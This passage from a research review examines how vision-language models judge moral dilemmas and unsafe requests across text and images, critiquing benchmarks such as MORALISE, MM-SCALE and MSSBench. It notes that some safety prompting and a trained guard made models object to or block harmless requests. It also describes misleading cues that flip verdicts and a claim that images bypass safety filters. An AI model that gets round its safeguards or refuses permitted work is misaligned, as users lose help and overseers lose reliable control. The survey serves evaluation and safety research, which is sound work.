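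The stories also affected judgments of other people's behaviour. In a test with 500 everyday situations, negative stories made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 over 20 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" than no story did, and over 15 points more likely than a neutral story did. GPT-4.1, the only proprietary model in the study, showed no reliable effect in this test or in a similar one with longer accounts of personal conflicts.

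Shaw and colleagues tested the images on only two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, each with 4 billion parameters. They describe the images' effect as similar to that of the stories but weaker. Negative images usually produced the lowest values of M, although the result was not statistically reliable for Qwen3-VL on the ambiguous scenarios. A picture of garbage, for example, can make a model slightly less likely to choose the right action in a scenario that doesn't involve garbage.

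We would expect weaker effects in the distractor study than the flip rates in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* An unpleasant picture only sets a mood, while a tick or a printed justification points to a particular verdict. The scenario is also complete without the picture. To answer an image-centric item in MORALISE, the model has to study the picture, so it is more likely to take in anything added to it.

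The two studies also use different measures, average shift in probability and flip rate, and a small shift can occur with a high flip rate or with no flips. If a negative picture lowers M from 0.90 to 0.80, the same action is still the more probable choice, so the verdict does not flip. If a cue changes ten verdicts in a hundred, five in each direction, the flip rate is 10%, but the average probability may not change. To compare the two kinds of cue fairly, researchers would have to test them on the same models and items and report both measures.

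The distractor study has a better control condition. Because every unpleasant picture has neutral counterparts, the researchers can separate the effect of its content from the effect of adding a picture. The images are also a fairly clear example of something that should carry no moral weight, since a photograph of garbage gives no reason to change a verdict about a hit-and-run.

### Remedies that need no training

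*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* also tests whether instructions can correct these failures without changing the model. One is a general instruction, placed before the item, to follow safety policies and disregard misleading content. Another asks the model to review its answer and correct anything that violates its ethical guidelines. The most elaborate asks the model to restate the text, describe the picture, look for anything manipulative, and judge the case without the manipulative content.

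The paper's abstract says that such remedies can partly restore stability, while its introduction calls them largely ineffective. Both descriptions refer to the same results. The general instruction restored 21.62% of the flipped verdicts, the review 37.57%, and the restatement 31.08%. "Partly" is accurate, but these remedies are weak for a model that people would rely on, since even the best of them left more than six in ten flipped verdicts unchanged.

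These averages cover all the manipulations in the study, including those that are not modality cues. The review leads partly because it worked well against one of those. The averages therefore don't measure how well any remedy works against a printed justification or a tick.

The measure is also one-sided, because it counts only verdicts that had flipped. With two possible verdicts, a model that answered at random would restore about half of them, more than any of the remedies did, but it would also change about half of the verdicts that the cue had not affected. A fair test has to report both numbers, and it should include items where the added information is true and relevant. An instruction to disregard anything that might sway the verdict could make a model ignore relevant facts, such as the air conditioning in the car, as well as irrelevant cues, such as the tick in the corner.

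The paper suggests that the remedies fail because models have a poor internal grasp of moral concepts. This is possible, but the results could have another explanation. A model may understand why neglect is wrong and still accept a false claim that no neglect took place. Better moral knowledge would not correct this mistake, because the model's error would be in trusting the claim.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning does not reliably help. When Lin and colleagues did this with o4-mini on MORALISE, its score for naming the violated norm rose from 63.57% to 65.06% on image-centric items but fell from 80.90% to 77.84% on text-centric ones. They suggest that the reasoning helped the model put visual evidence into words but led it to overinterpret cases that the text had already made clear. The changes are small and come from a single model, so this explanation is still a guess.

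## The same dilemma shown as text, as a caption and as an image

The text-centric and image-centric items in MORALISE describe different events, so they can't be used to test whether a model judges the same event differently when it sees it rather than reads about it. Yang and colleagues built Moral Dilemma Simulation (March 2026) to make that comparison. The program generates dilemmas and presents each as plain text, as a caption written by the model under test, and as an image.

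### How the dilemmas are made

The program starts from 23 dilemmas. Some set lives against lives, as in the trolley problem or a case about a sinking lifeboat. In others two values conflict, as when someone must decide whether to call the parents of a friend who is bleeding from self-harm, after promising the friend not to tell them. Each dilemma has eight versions, because three features can each be present or absent: direct physical force, harm to one person as a means of helping others, and a personal benefit for the person deciding.

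A drawing engine renders the scene in the style of a simple video game, with small pixel figures on a map, and prints the written dilemma on the same image. The 84,240 samples fall into three sets. In 2,105 samples, only the number of lives on each side varies. Another 71,895 vary one attribute of the characters at a time, such as age or profession, with equal numbers on both sides. The remaining 10,240 are trolley problems that vary the numbers together with race, gender and profession.

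Yang and colleagues tested six models: LLaVA-v1.6-34B, LLaMA-3.2-90B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8 and 32 billion parameters), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. In the text presentation, a model reads a short description of the dilemma. In the caption presentation, it first describes the image and transcribes the words printed in it, then decides from that text alone. In the image presentation, it gets the image and an instruction to answer. All three allow only "yes" or "no".

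The caption divides the overall difference into two parts:

image − text = (caption − text) + (image − caption)

The first part is meant to measure the effect of added detail, since captions of the scene average more than 400 tokens, while the plain description is a short paragraph. The second is meant to measure the effect of seeing the scene as an image.

### What changed in the image

When only the numbers vary, a model that weighs outcomes should act more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed improves. LLaMA-3.2-90B did so in text. It acted about 10% of the time when acting would save one life for every ten sacrificed, and about 60% when it would save ten for every one sacrificed. In images, its rate stayed between 30% and 35% whatever the ratio. The curve for the smaller Qwen3-VL also flattened in images. Captions mostly gave the same curves as text, so the added detail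 doesn't explain the change.

LLaVA's rate of acting rose from about 10% in text to nearly 100% in images, which looks like the most dramatic result. However, the paper's appendix shows that LLaVA was almost insensitive to the numbers in every presentation, so the image changed its usual answer from "no" to "yes" rather than removing a sensitivity it had in text. Because "yes" means acting in these dilemmas, a general tendency to agree when shown a picture would produce the same result. Rewording the questions so that "no" means acting would help distinguish that tendency from a shift toward acting.

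For the moral features, Yang and colleagues report log odds. If *p* is the probability of acting, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In its simplest form, their regression is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·force + *b*₂·means + *b*₃·benefit

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A negative coefficient means that the feature makes the model less likely to act, and a positive one means that it makes the model more likely to act. The table gives the coefficients that the paper reports in its text.

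| Feature and model | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal benefit, LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.46 |
| Harm as a means, LLaMA-3.2-90B | −0.42 | −0.24 | +0.06 |
| Harm as a means, GPT-4o-mini | not significant | −0.02 | +0.15 |

Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds. For LLaVA, a personal benefit multiplied the odds of acting by 0.84 in text and by 1.58 in images. If the model would otherwise have acted half the time, the benefit would lower that to 46% in text and raise it to 61% in images. The shift is moderate, and a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't easily explain it, because *b*₀ would account for that tendency.

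Whether the shift is a moral failure depends on the case. The paper describes it as a loss of altruism, but the benefit can include the decider's own survival, and according to the paper's appendix, people often excuse self-preservation when lives are at stake. The change in attitude to harm as a means is easier to criticize, at least for those who think that using someone to save others is worse than harming them as a side effect.

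Two models were more consistent across the three presentations. Gemini-2.5-flash remained sensitive to the numbers in images, and a personal benefit influenced it to a similar degree in all three presentations. That influence was stronger than in the other models, so Gemini was not more altruistic. The larger Qwen3-VL was also more consistent than the smaller one. Yang and colleagues suggest that scale gives some protection, but LLaMA, the largest open model they tested at 90 billion parameters, was one of the clearest failures.

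### Reading from pixels and seeing a scene

The image presentation changes two things at once. The model has to read the dilemma from pixels instead of receiving it as text tokens, and it also sees a scene. A complete experiment would separate them:

| | No scene | With the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma as ordinary text | text presentation | missing |
| Dilemma printed in the image | missing | image presentation |

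If LLaMA's curve flattened when the dilemma was printed on a blank background, the cause would be reading text from an image. The scene would be the cause if the curve flattened only when the scene was added to ordinary text. The caption presentation can't replace these two missing conditions, because it turns both the printed words and the scene back into text.

Yang and colleagues tried to rule out reading problems by asking the models to transcribe the printed words. They state that every model's transcriptions were more than 95% similar to the original, but their appendix lists two exceptions on the trolley set, GPT-4o-mini at 67% and LLaMA at 84%. These scores count refusals as failures, so they may understate how well the models can read. In the caption presentation, the researchers replaced refused transcriptions with the original text so that the model had the full dilemma, but they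 made no such replacement in the image presentation.

Poor transcription can't explain the flattened curves, since LLaMA and the smaller Qwen3-VL both scored about 99% or higher on transcription for the set that varied the numbers. But a model that can copy out a paragraph when asked may still make little use of it when giving a one-word verdict. The misleading justifications discussed earlier had less influence when researchers printed them in the image, even on models that could evidently read them, and the number of lives at stake might lose influence in the same way.

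The caption prompt also makes the caption and image presentations harder to compare. It asks the model to describe the dilemma, its consequences and "related moral conflict", and to include the characters' attributes. The model has therefore written out what is at stake before it judges a caption, whereas in the image presentation it must answer immediately. The difference between the two presentations includes the benefit of this preparation as well as the effect of seeing the image. A useful control would have the model write the same caption and then decide with the image still in view. If its answers matched those in the caption presentation, the preparation would explain the difference, and seeing the image would do little harm.

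### Weaker preferences and a larger share

In text, the six models preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old, and civilians over criminals. They also favoured women over men, the poor over the rich, and people in poor health over the healthy. Nearly all these preferences moved toward zero in images. For humans over animals, preference strength was about 0.9 in text and apparently below 0.5 in images. (The paper attaches both figures to text, presumably by mistake.)

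Yang and colleagues count this as a degradation of social values. That is reasonable for humans and animals, since few people would want models to stop distinguishing between them. It is much less convincing for gender or wealth. Many people think a rescuer should give rich and poor equal weight, and on that view the models did better with images. The study uses the models' text answers as its standard throughout, but the preferences in those answers may themselves be faulty.

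The pictures also show only species, skin colour, gender, age and profession. The program gives wealth, education and fitness only in the printed words. If the preference for the poor over the rich weakened along with the others, the model must have made less use of a printed word, because no image shows whether a character is rich or poor.

The paper reports that demographic preferences collapse with images, but another of its results seems to show the opposite. For the trolley set, the researchers trained a simpler statistical model to imitate each VLM's decisions, then used SHAP, a method based on game theory, to estimate how much each factor contributed to each prediction. In the smaller Qwen3-VL, character attributes accounted for 58% of the explained decisions with captions and 95% with images, while the share for the number of people fell from about 22% to under 5%. The paper concludes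 that images amplify demographic bias.

Both findings can be true because the second is about shares of influence. Suppose, in invented units, that characters contribute 5.8 to the decisions with captions, numbers contribute 2.2, and the general tendency to act contributes 2.0. The characters' share is then 58%. Suppose that with images the contributions fall to 1.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The characters' influence has dropped by two thirds, but their share has risen to 95% because the other two contributions fell by a larger proportion. Only the contributions before normalization could show whether demographic attributes gained influence in absolute terms.

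Averaging can also hide an effect. If a model favours women when they are doctors and men when they are soldiers, its average gender preference could be close to zero even though gender changed many decisions. The SHAP shares use absolute values, so opposite effects add up instead of cancelling. The paper finds that combinations of attributes across characters matter more in images. Its measure of these combinations rises from about 0.20 with captions to about 0.40 with images for the larger Qwen3-VL. That measure is also normalized, so the combinations may have had a stronger effect or may only have made up a larger share of a smaller total.

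### Fast and slow thinking

Yang and colleagues liken the models' answers to images to fast, intuitive thinking in people, and their answers to text to slow deliberation. This comparison fits the models' insensitivity to numbers, but fits poorly with their greater willingness to harm. In Greene's account of trolley judgments, which the paper relies on, quick emotional reactions make people refuse to harm one person for the sake of others, whereas LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini became less reluctant to cause such harm when they were given the image.

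The experiment also does not measure deliberation directly. A model that answers in one word has no more room to reason in writing about a text dilemma than about an image. The comparison with human thinking is therefore a hypothesis about the pattern of answers. Researchers could test it by varying how much the models write before they decide, with the same limits for text, captions and images.

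The paper also claims that images bypass safety filters, the safeguards that make a model decline a request. It cites a "high refusal rate" for Gemini in text that falls almost to zero in images. According to the appendix, the rates on the set that varies single attributes were 1.06% for text, 1.03% for captions and 0.51% for images. On the trolley set they were 0.55%, 0.91% and 0.06%. Refusals were rarer with images, but they were already rare with text, and the researchers had turned down Gemini's adjustable filters. These figures do little to explain why other models changed their verdicts. The paper also suggests that the gap exists because safety training has covered text better than images, but supporting that explanation requires evidence from training itself.

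### A dilemma inside a game

A second comparison, in *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives models much more than a static picture. It uses *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player controls androids and chooses how the story continues. In one chapter, an inventor offers an android detective information about a series of dangerous incidents if the detective shoots another android. The researchers also wrote a text-only version of this choice and tested 12 models on both versions, with 118 answers per model.

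Nine of the 12 models shot the android less often in the game than in the text version, with differences significant at the study's threshold of *p* < 0.1 and also at the more common 0.05. The other three had shot it in fewer than 4% of answers to the text version, so their rates could hardly fall. No model shot more often in the game, and GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 100% to 0%.

The two versions differ in context as well as medium. In the game, the model has followed the chapter, read its dialogue and kept notes on the story. Its human partner is visibly uncomfortable and urges it to leave, which the text version doesn't mention. To separate some of these influences, Li and colleagues tested seven models, adding the dialogue and the screenshots to the text version one at a time. The table shows how often each model shot the android.

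| Model | Text only | With images | With dialogue | With both | Game chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1% | 26.3% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.8% | 27.4% | 19.9% | 53.1% | 16.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6% | 41.1% | 13.5% | 38.8% | 39.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% | 13.6% | 27.1% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
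| o3 | 87.3% | 40.2% | 64.2% | 17.5% | 0.0% |

Images alone lowered the rate of shooting the android in every model, though only slightly in Mistral Small 3.1, so seeing the scene probably matters. But dialogue alone also lowered it in every model, and for GPT-4o it had almost the same effect as the images. The story may also contribute a lot. With both dialogue and images, o3 still shot the android in 17.5% of its answers and GLM-4.5V in 30.5%, and both stopped completely only in the full chapter. The headline result is therefore better evidence for testing models in realistic situations than for a claim about vision.

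The effect of the images depends on how they are shown. The main experiment combines 16 screenshots into a single grid. With images but no dialogue, Gemma's shooting rate was 26.3% with the grid, 3.4% with only the latest screenshot, and 64.4% with the 16 screenshots in sequence. The rate for the text-only version was 38.1%, so images made Gemma more or less likely to shoot depending on the layout. Changing the text-only version from "you are an android" to a story about an android raised its rate to 91.5%. An effect of modality measured with one layout and one wording could easily reverse with another.

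The game is also well known, and the models' training data may have included guides to it. When the researchers replaced the characters' names, the rates changed in no consistent direction. The rate for GPT-4.1 with dialogue rose from 0.6% to 13.6%, while the rate for o3 fell from 64.2% to 48.3%. This is some evidence against simple recall, though a model could recognize a famous scene without the names.

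### Social bias that appears with a portrait

Pictures weakened preferences between groups in Moral Dilemma Simulation, but *Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It tested for bias in educational decisions using 1,350 generated portraits of students who varied in race, gender, social class, hobbies and health. In one task, a model chose between two equally qualified students. In another, it matched students with positive or negative words.

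To measure the effect of the images, the researchers compared the portraits with written descriptions. They scored bias from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as equal treatment, and defined severity as the distance from 0.5. In choices between students, severity rose from 0.009 with descriptions to 0.187 with portraits for race, from 0.063 to 0.154 for social class, and from 0.045 to 0.128 for health. The scores for gender and hobbies also rose, but did not differ significantly from equal treatment in either format.

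A severity of 0.187 corresponds to choosing one group about 69% of the time, excluding refusals and unreadable answers. Severity doesn't measure which group is favoured, but the models in the study usually favoured healthier students and those from poorer backgrounds.

This comparison used only GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for other models. A written description also states the student's race, whereas a portrait leaves the model to infer it. Safety training may have made GPT-4o less likely to show bias when race is stated explicitly, in which case the result depends on whether race is stated or implied. Testing a description that only hinted at race, for example through the student's name, would help to check this. If the bias appeared there too, it would not be specific to images.

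Differences in the materials may help explain the opposite findings. The portraits in *Edu-MMBias* convey race and health through a person's appearance, and GPT-4o treated the groups almost equally in text. The game-like images have tiny figures and printed labels, and the models already had strong preferences in text. An image can thus introduce a preference or weaken one, depending on what it shows and how the model responds to text alone.

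### Judging a caption instead of the image

Since captions produced answers closer to those in text, an obvious remedy is to have the model describe the image first and judge only the description. In the two rows of the earlier table that have all three coefficients, replacing the image with a caption removes most of the shift between text and image. The reduction is 0.51 of 0.63 (about 81%) for LLaVA and personal benefit, and 0.30 of 0.48 (about 63%) for LLaMA and harm as a means. However, captions also weakened some of the preferences between groups, and they moved the smaller Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o-mini toward care and loyalty when values conflicted.

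In an earlier workshop paper, *Is a Good Description Worth a Thousand Pictures?*, Memarian, Laleh and colleagues (2024) asked whether aligning a model that takes images could be reduced to aligning one that reads descriptions. They report virtually no loss in moral judgment for GPT-4 and a relatively small one for LLaVA. If this held generally, developers could rely on the safety training that models have already had in text. But both models are now several generations old, and an average loss near zero could still hide serious errors on the images that are hardest to describe.

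Moral Dilemma Simulation is an easy case for this remedy. The image contains the whole dilemma in print, so an accurate transcription supplies everything the model needs, even if the caption describes the scene poorly. An image-centric item in MORALISE has no such text, so the model loses any morally relevant detail that the caption omits. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), a study of how vision and language models represent the same content, notes that no one description captures everything an image means and that a single sentence can suit many images. For example, "a woman reading in the driver's seat" fits both a parked car and a moving one. The verdict depends on whether the car is moving, but a captioner that isn't given the moral question may not mention it.

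Telling the captioner about the action would make it more likely to include the right detail, but it would also let the model's language prior influence the caption. If that prior favors theft, the captioner might write that a man "steals" a bicycle when the photograph only shows him opening a lock. The judge never receives the photograph, so it could not correct the word, and the shortcut would remain in the captioning step.

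Captions have the practical advantage that people can read them and check them against the image. A developer could also instruct the captioner to leave out a student's race, which might prevent the kind of bias found with the portraits. But the developer has to know in advance what is irrelevant, which is much easier for a choice between equally qualified students than for an open question about what is happening in a photograph.

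## Judgments that need the text and the image together

A caption can leave out the detail that decides a case, and it may be impossible to identify that detail without considering the picture and the action together. The revised MM-SCALE paper tests whether models can combine the two. Park and colleagues evaluated three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL) and three proprietary ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They used three prompts: a plain request, a request with three examples, and an instruction to reason in writing before answering.

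### Rating actions and putting them in order

In the first two tasks, the researchers compare the model's ratings on the five-point scale with the average human ratings, then check whether the two sets of ratings rank the actions in the same order.

One measure of the order is NDCG@5, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, which comes from research on search engines. It takes the top five places in the model's ranking and gives the higher places more weight. In its simplest form,

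DCG = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + … + r₅/log₂6

where r₁ is the human rating of the action that the model ranked first, r₂ the rating of the second, and so on. Dividing this sum by its value for the best possible order gives a score of at most 1.

All six models score 0.93–0.95 with every prompt. But even poor rankings score high on this measure when there are only a few actions to rank, and MM-SCALE has an average of 2.6 per image. If people rated three actions 4, 3 and 2, the reverse order would still score 0.85, and the average over all six possible orders would be 0.93. Park and colleagues warn that the measure overstates how well models agree with people, but they give no score for random ordering. Other versions of the formula lower the score more for mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the 0.93–0.95 reflects agreement with people.

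The ratings are also less accurate than the paper suggests when it calls them "broadly usable on the human scale". They miss the average human rating by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Judging by the distribution of ratings in the whole dataset, a model that answered 4 every time would miss by only about one point.

The paper also reports the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen acceptable action above a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The open models score 0.52–0.54 and the proprietary ones 0.51–0.69, so most barely separate the actions people condemned from the rest.

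The second, stricter task compares two actions written for the same image, with average human ratings at least one point apart, and checks whether the model gives the higher rating to the action that people rated higher. A tie counts as half correct. Accuracy ranges from 0.53 to 0.62, and for some combinations of model and prompt the margin of error includes the chance level of 0.5.

To see how well a person would do, the researchers compared each annotator's ordering with that of the other two, which gave a human score of 0.718. When they left out the actions on which annotators disagreed most, people scored up to 0.80 and the best model 0.66. Disagreement among people therefore explains some of the models' low scores but not the gap between models and people.

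Written reasoning did not reliably help. It led models to use fewer of the five ratings. For example, Claude's two most common ratings made up 79% of its answers with reasoning, up from 63% without it. This produced more ties, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same.

### Where the ordering fails

Park and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the evidence people said they used to judge each action. Accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower when people reported different evidence for the two actions. The table shows the range across the six models, with the evidence labeled "text", "image" or "both".

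| Evidence for the two actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text and text | 56–69% |
| Image and image | 54–60% |
| Both and both | 54–62% |
| Text and both | 58–70% |
| Text and image | 46–54% |
| Image and both | 40–52% |

The hardest pairs combine an action judged from the image with one judged from the image and text together. Park and colleagues infer that models do not distinguish an image that determines a judgment from one that only modifies it. But the annotators' labels were also least reliable for image-grounded items. The gap between the two actions' ratings may also differ across types of pairs. Park and colleagues suggest that pairs of "text" and "both" are easy because text-grounded actions tend to have extreme ratings. Comparing pairs with equally large rating gaps would show how much of the difference in difficulty comes from the type of evidence.

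The first row of the table is a larger problem for the idea that the models' difficulty lies in combining evidence. People said that the words alone had settled both judgments in each pair, yet the models ordered only 56–69% of these pairs correctly. Much of the shortfall therefore appears even where the picture should hardly matter. The models may have different moral standards from the annotators, or the ratings may be too noisy to order reliably. A human score for each row would help separate these explanations.

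### What the words alone could achieve

The ordering test compares two actions that share an image and differ only in wording. A rule based only on the image would rate both the same and score 50%, so the test rules out image shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out text shortcuts. In the water-bottle example, Park and colleagues say that a model fails to judge the text in its visual context if it ranks accepting the drink below pressuring someone to drink. But a model without the picture could easily get this order right, since pressuring someone to drink sounds worse than accepting a drink.

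Zhang and colleagues show that text alone can be enough to separate harmful from harmless requests about the same image. They paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal states, to tell the two apart. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.94 with the photographs and 0.96 when they replaced every photograph with a plain grey canvas. It did just as well on pairs without obvious hazard words. MM-SCALE needs a similar text-only baseline, which Park and colleagues do not report.

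The reverse of their test would use counterfactual pairs that keep the action fixed and change the picture, such as reading in an armchair and reading at the wheel of a moving car. A text-only rule would score 50%. MM-SCALE was not designed to include such cases, because each image has its own set of actions. Some short actions may recur under different images by chance. Researchers could search the released data for these repeats, but they would need to find enough with clearly different human ratings.

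### What the stated reasons rest on

The third task assesses the written reasoning instead of the rating. A second model, GPT-4o, acts as a verifier and reads the reasoning alongside the image and the action. The test is whether the verdict would plausibly change if the image, or the text, were removed, so reasoning that only describes the picture doesn't count as using it. The verifier then labels the reasoning as resting on the text, the image, both, nothing in particular, or something that isn't in the picture.

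The most common error is *under-grounding*, in which a model's reasoning relies on the text or on neither input, even though people said the image mattered. Models made this error on 54–79% of the items where people said so. They made the opposite error, treating the image as necessary, on 18–44% of the items where people had relied on the text.

Claude Opus 4.7 has by far the lowest rate of the second error (18%) and the highest rate of under-grounding (79%). It seems to avoid giving the picture too much weight because it rarely uses the picture at all. To check whether the other models are more selective, we can subtract each model's under-grounding rate from 100%, which gives how often its reasoning used the picture when people had used it too.

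| Model | Reasoning depends on the picture, text items | Reasoning depends on the picture, image and both items |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.1% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 41.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 41.0% |

For each model, the values in the two columns are nearly the same. The models differ in how often their reasoning relies on the picture, but according to the verifier, none relies on it much more when people found it relevant. Training a model to mention visual evidence more often would raise both values and reduce under-grounding, but it would not make the model better at choosing its evidence.

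The verifier's labels matched those of human annotators on 71.5% of a sample of 200 rationales. Most of the mismatches were between "image" and "both", which would not affect the table. Two newer verifiers matched people's labels about 84% of the time on whether the picture mattered at all. Errors at that rate, together with the noise in the original labels, could hide a modest difference between the columns but probably not a large one.

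Claude's error pattern is less certain. In a separate comparison of five models on 500 actions, Claude had the lowest under-grounding rate, at 55%, and LLaVA-OneVision had the highest, at 77%. LLaVA-OneVision's rate in the main results was 55%. The paper does not explain the reversal. Claude's main results therefore illustrate how one error can replace the other, but they may not reflect a stable trait of the model.

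### Removing the evidence

Stated reasons can differ from whatever produced the verdict, so Park and colleagues also tested behaviour. If the verifier classified the reasoning as based on the image, they replaced the image with a grey patch and asked again. If it was based on the text, they replaced the action with a generic placeholder, and if it was based on both, they tried each replacement in turn. They counted how often the rating changed by at least one point.

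The rating changed in 31–44% of the cases that supposedly depended on the image, 49–63% of those that depended on the text, and 64–79% of those that depended on both. Park and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning often makes the image look important when the rating depends more on the text.

This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. Without the action, the model has nothing specific to judge, so its rating is likely to change, whereas without the picture it still has an action to rate. Ratings in the "both" cases also had two chances to change instead of one.

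Models rarely encounter grey patches in place of a scene, so a rating may change because the input is strange rather than because a morally relevant detail is gone. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the results as a measure of sensitivity, not proof of what the model relied on internally. A useful control would be to remove the picture when the reasoning rested on the text. If the rating changed just as often, the verifier's label would be weak evidence of the picture's influence. Replacing the image with a realistic one that differs in a single fact would be even better, though harder to arrange.

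### The same request in a safe and an unsafe scene

Safety researchers have already built the mirror test that MM-SCALE lacks, partly because the written requests in earlier benchmarks already revealed the danger. *VLSBench* (2024) found that simple training on text was therefore enough to make models reject the unsafe inputs in several multimodal safety tests.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Situational Safety*, paired each request with one image in which it is safe and one in which it is not. For example, a question about how to practise running is safe with an image of a clean walkway but unsafe with an image of a cliff edge. Their benchmark, MSSBench, has 1,960 request-image pairs. Most concern injury or damage, but some are closer to everyday morality, such as those about behaviour that would be disruptive or offend religious beliefs in a particular place.

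Models from 2024 often answered unsafe requests as well as safe ones. On the conversational part of MSSBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded appropriately to 94.8% of the safe cases but only 43.5% of the unsafe ones, while the figures for GPT-4o were 98.8% and 19.8%. Asking models to reason explicitly about safety improved their average but also made them object more often to harmless requests.

More recently, *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a small open model. It scored 57% on MSSBench, where answering every request would score 50%. On SIUO, a benchmark of texts and images that are safe separately but unsafe together, it gave a safe and useful answer to 47% of the items. Larger models may do better.

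He and colleagues also trained a guard, a model that checks requests or answers before the user receives a reply. When checking answers, it handled 84% of the unsafe household-robot tasks in MSSBench correctly, compared with 6% for the untrained model in the same role. But the balanced score, which counts safe and unsafe cases equally, rose only from 57% to 62%, so the guard probably blocked many harmless tasks too. It did not improve the results on SIUO.

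MSSBench has the opposite weakness to MM-SCALE. The request stays the same, which rules out text shortcuts, but a model can still judge by the image alone. Zhang and colleagues examined the conversational part and found that none of its 578 images is safe with one request and unsafe with another. A model could respond cautiously to every image it recognizes as a cliff, whatever the user wants to do there. Probes given only the visual tokens reached an AUC of 0.88–0.90 on images they had not been trained on. The other four benchmarks in the audit also had image shortcuts.

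### Changing the request and the image

To rule out both kinds of shortcut, a test has to vary the text and the image together, as in the earlier example of fresh and spoiled food. Zhang and colleagues used MSSBench to build 600 groups of four cases. Each group pairs a safe scene and a dangerous scene with each of two requests, one for a description and one for help with an action. Only the request for help in the dangerous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the text or only the image can rank that case first in at most half of the groups.

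A probe on the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 95.8% of them, so the model's internal states contain the information needed for the judgment. But a second probe reached 93.0% when the picture and the request were processed in separate runs of the model and joined only afterwards. A probe can therefore do most of the combining itself, and the first probe's success doesn't show that the model had combined the two. By the last layer before the answer, the first probe's score had fallen to 83.1%. In a smaller model, SmolVLM2, it fell from 93.0% to 55.6%. This might mean that models lose the combined information before they respond, but the researchers did not measure the responses.

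*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) takes a related approach, using pairs of examples in which the text and the image are each meant to be harmless alone. In some pairs only the prompt changes, and in others only the image does. A model that does well on both kinds of pair can't be using just one modality throughout, but it could use a different shortcut for each kind unless the test mixes them.

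He and colleagues tested models on groups of four image-request pairs, each made by combining two images with two requests. In one group, the images show two parts of a lifting sling, one of them visibly frayed. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about using the sling in a lesson without a load. The model has to judge whether each combination is risky and choose whether to allow the request, warn the user, ask for more information or refuse. In 60 of the groups, changing the request affects the risk differently depending on the image.

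The trained guard labeled the risk correctly in all four cases for 19 of these 60 groups, while the two untrained Qwen3-VL models did so for none. The untrained models also succeeded on only one of the 60 groups that do not require combining the text and the image, so they may have struggled with the unfamiliar labels, which include a third option for uncertainty, rather than with combining the two.

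Training made the guard better at labelling combined risks but not at acting on them. In the 60 groups that require combining the text and the image, the trained guard chose all four actions correctly in 20, compared with 18 for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 22 for the 8-billion one. These counts come from subtracting the results for the other groups from the published totals. The guard's overall advantage in choosing actions came entirely from the groups that do not require combination.

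### Failing to recognize and failing to integrate

A model can fail a combined case in at least two ways. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of each from SIUO. In one, a user wants to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", but the picture suggests that the friend may not be able to use both. The model overlooks this and writes a cheerful invitation. In the other, the model recognizes that the topic is eating 1,000 burgers in 24 hours but doesn't connect this with any health risk.

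Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compose and Fuse*, tried to separate recognition from integration using simple logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, Bob is curious and curious people are purple, and the model has to work out what follows. The rules are always in text, but the facts can appear as text, as speech, or as a small diagram linking a person to a property. In the most demanding version, the answer depends on three facts, one in each modality. The table compares scores on this version with scores when all three facts are in the same modality; guessing would score 25%.

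| Model | All facts in text | All in diagrams | All in speech | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5d | 87.7% | 50.5% | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 92.4% | 74.8% | 89.3% | 48.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 99.6% | 80.0% | 82.2% | 79.1% |
| Average | 94.6% | 73.2% | 82.4% | 52.0% |

Models did worse on the split version than on any single-modality version. If their only problem were handling diagrams or speech less well than text, the split score should fall between the best and worst single-modality scores. In a separate check on a simpler type of puzzle, three of the models recognized the individual facts almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is integration, not perception. The size of the problem varies by model, though, since Phi-4 did almost as well with split facts as with diagrams alone.

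Accuracy improved substantially when the model listed all the facts before reasoning about them. But in the puzzles used, a single fact decided the answer and the others were distractions. The method may also help when a model has to combine several facts, but the experiment didn't test that.

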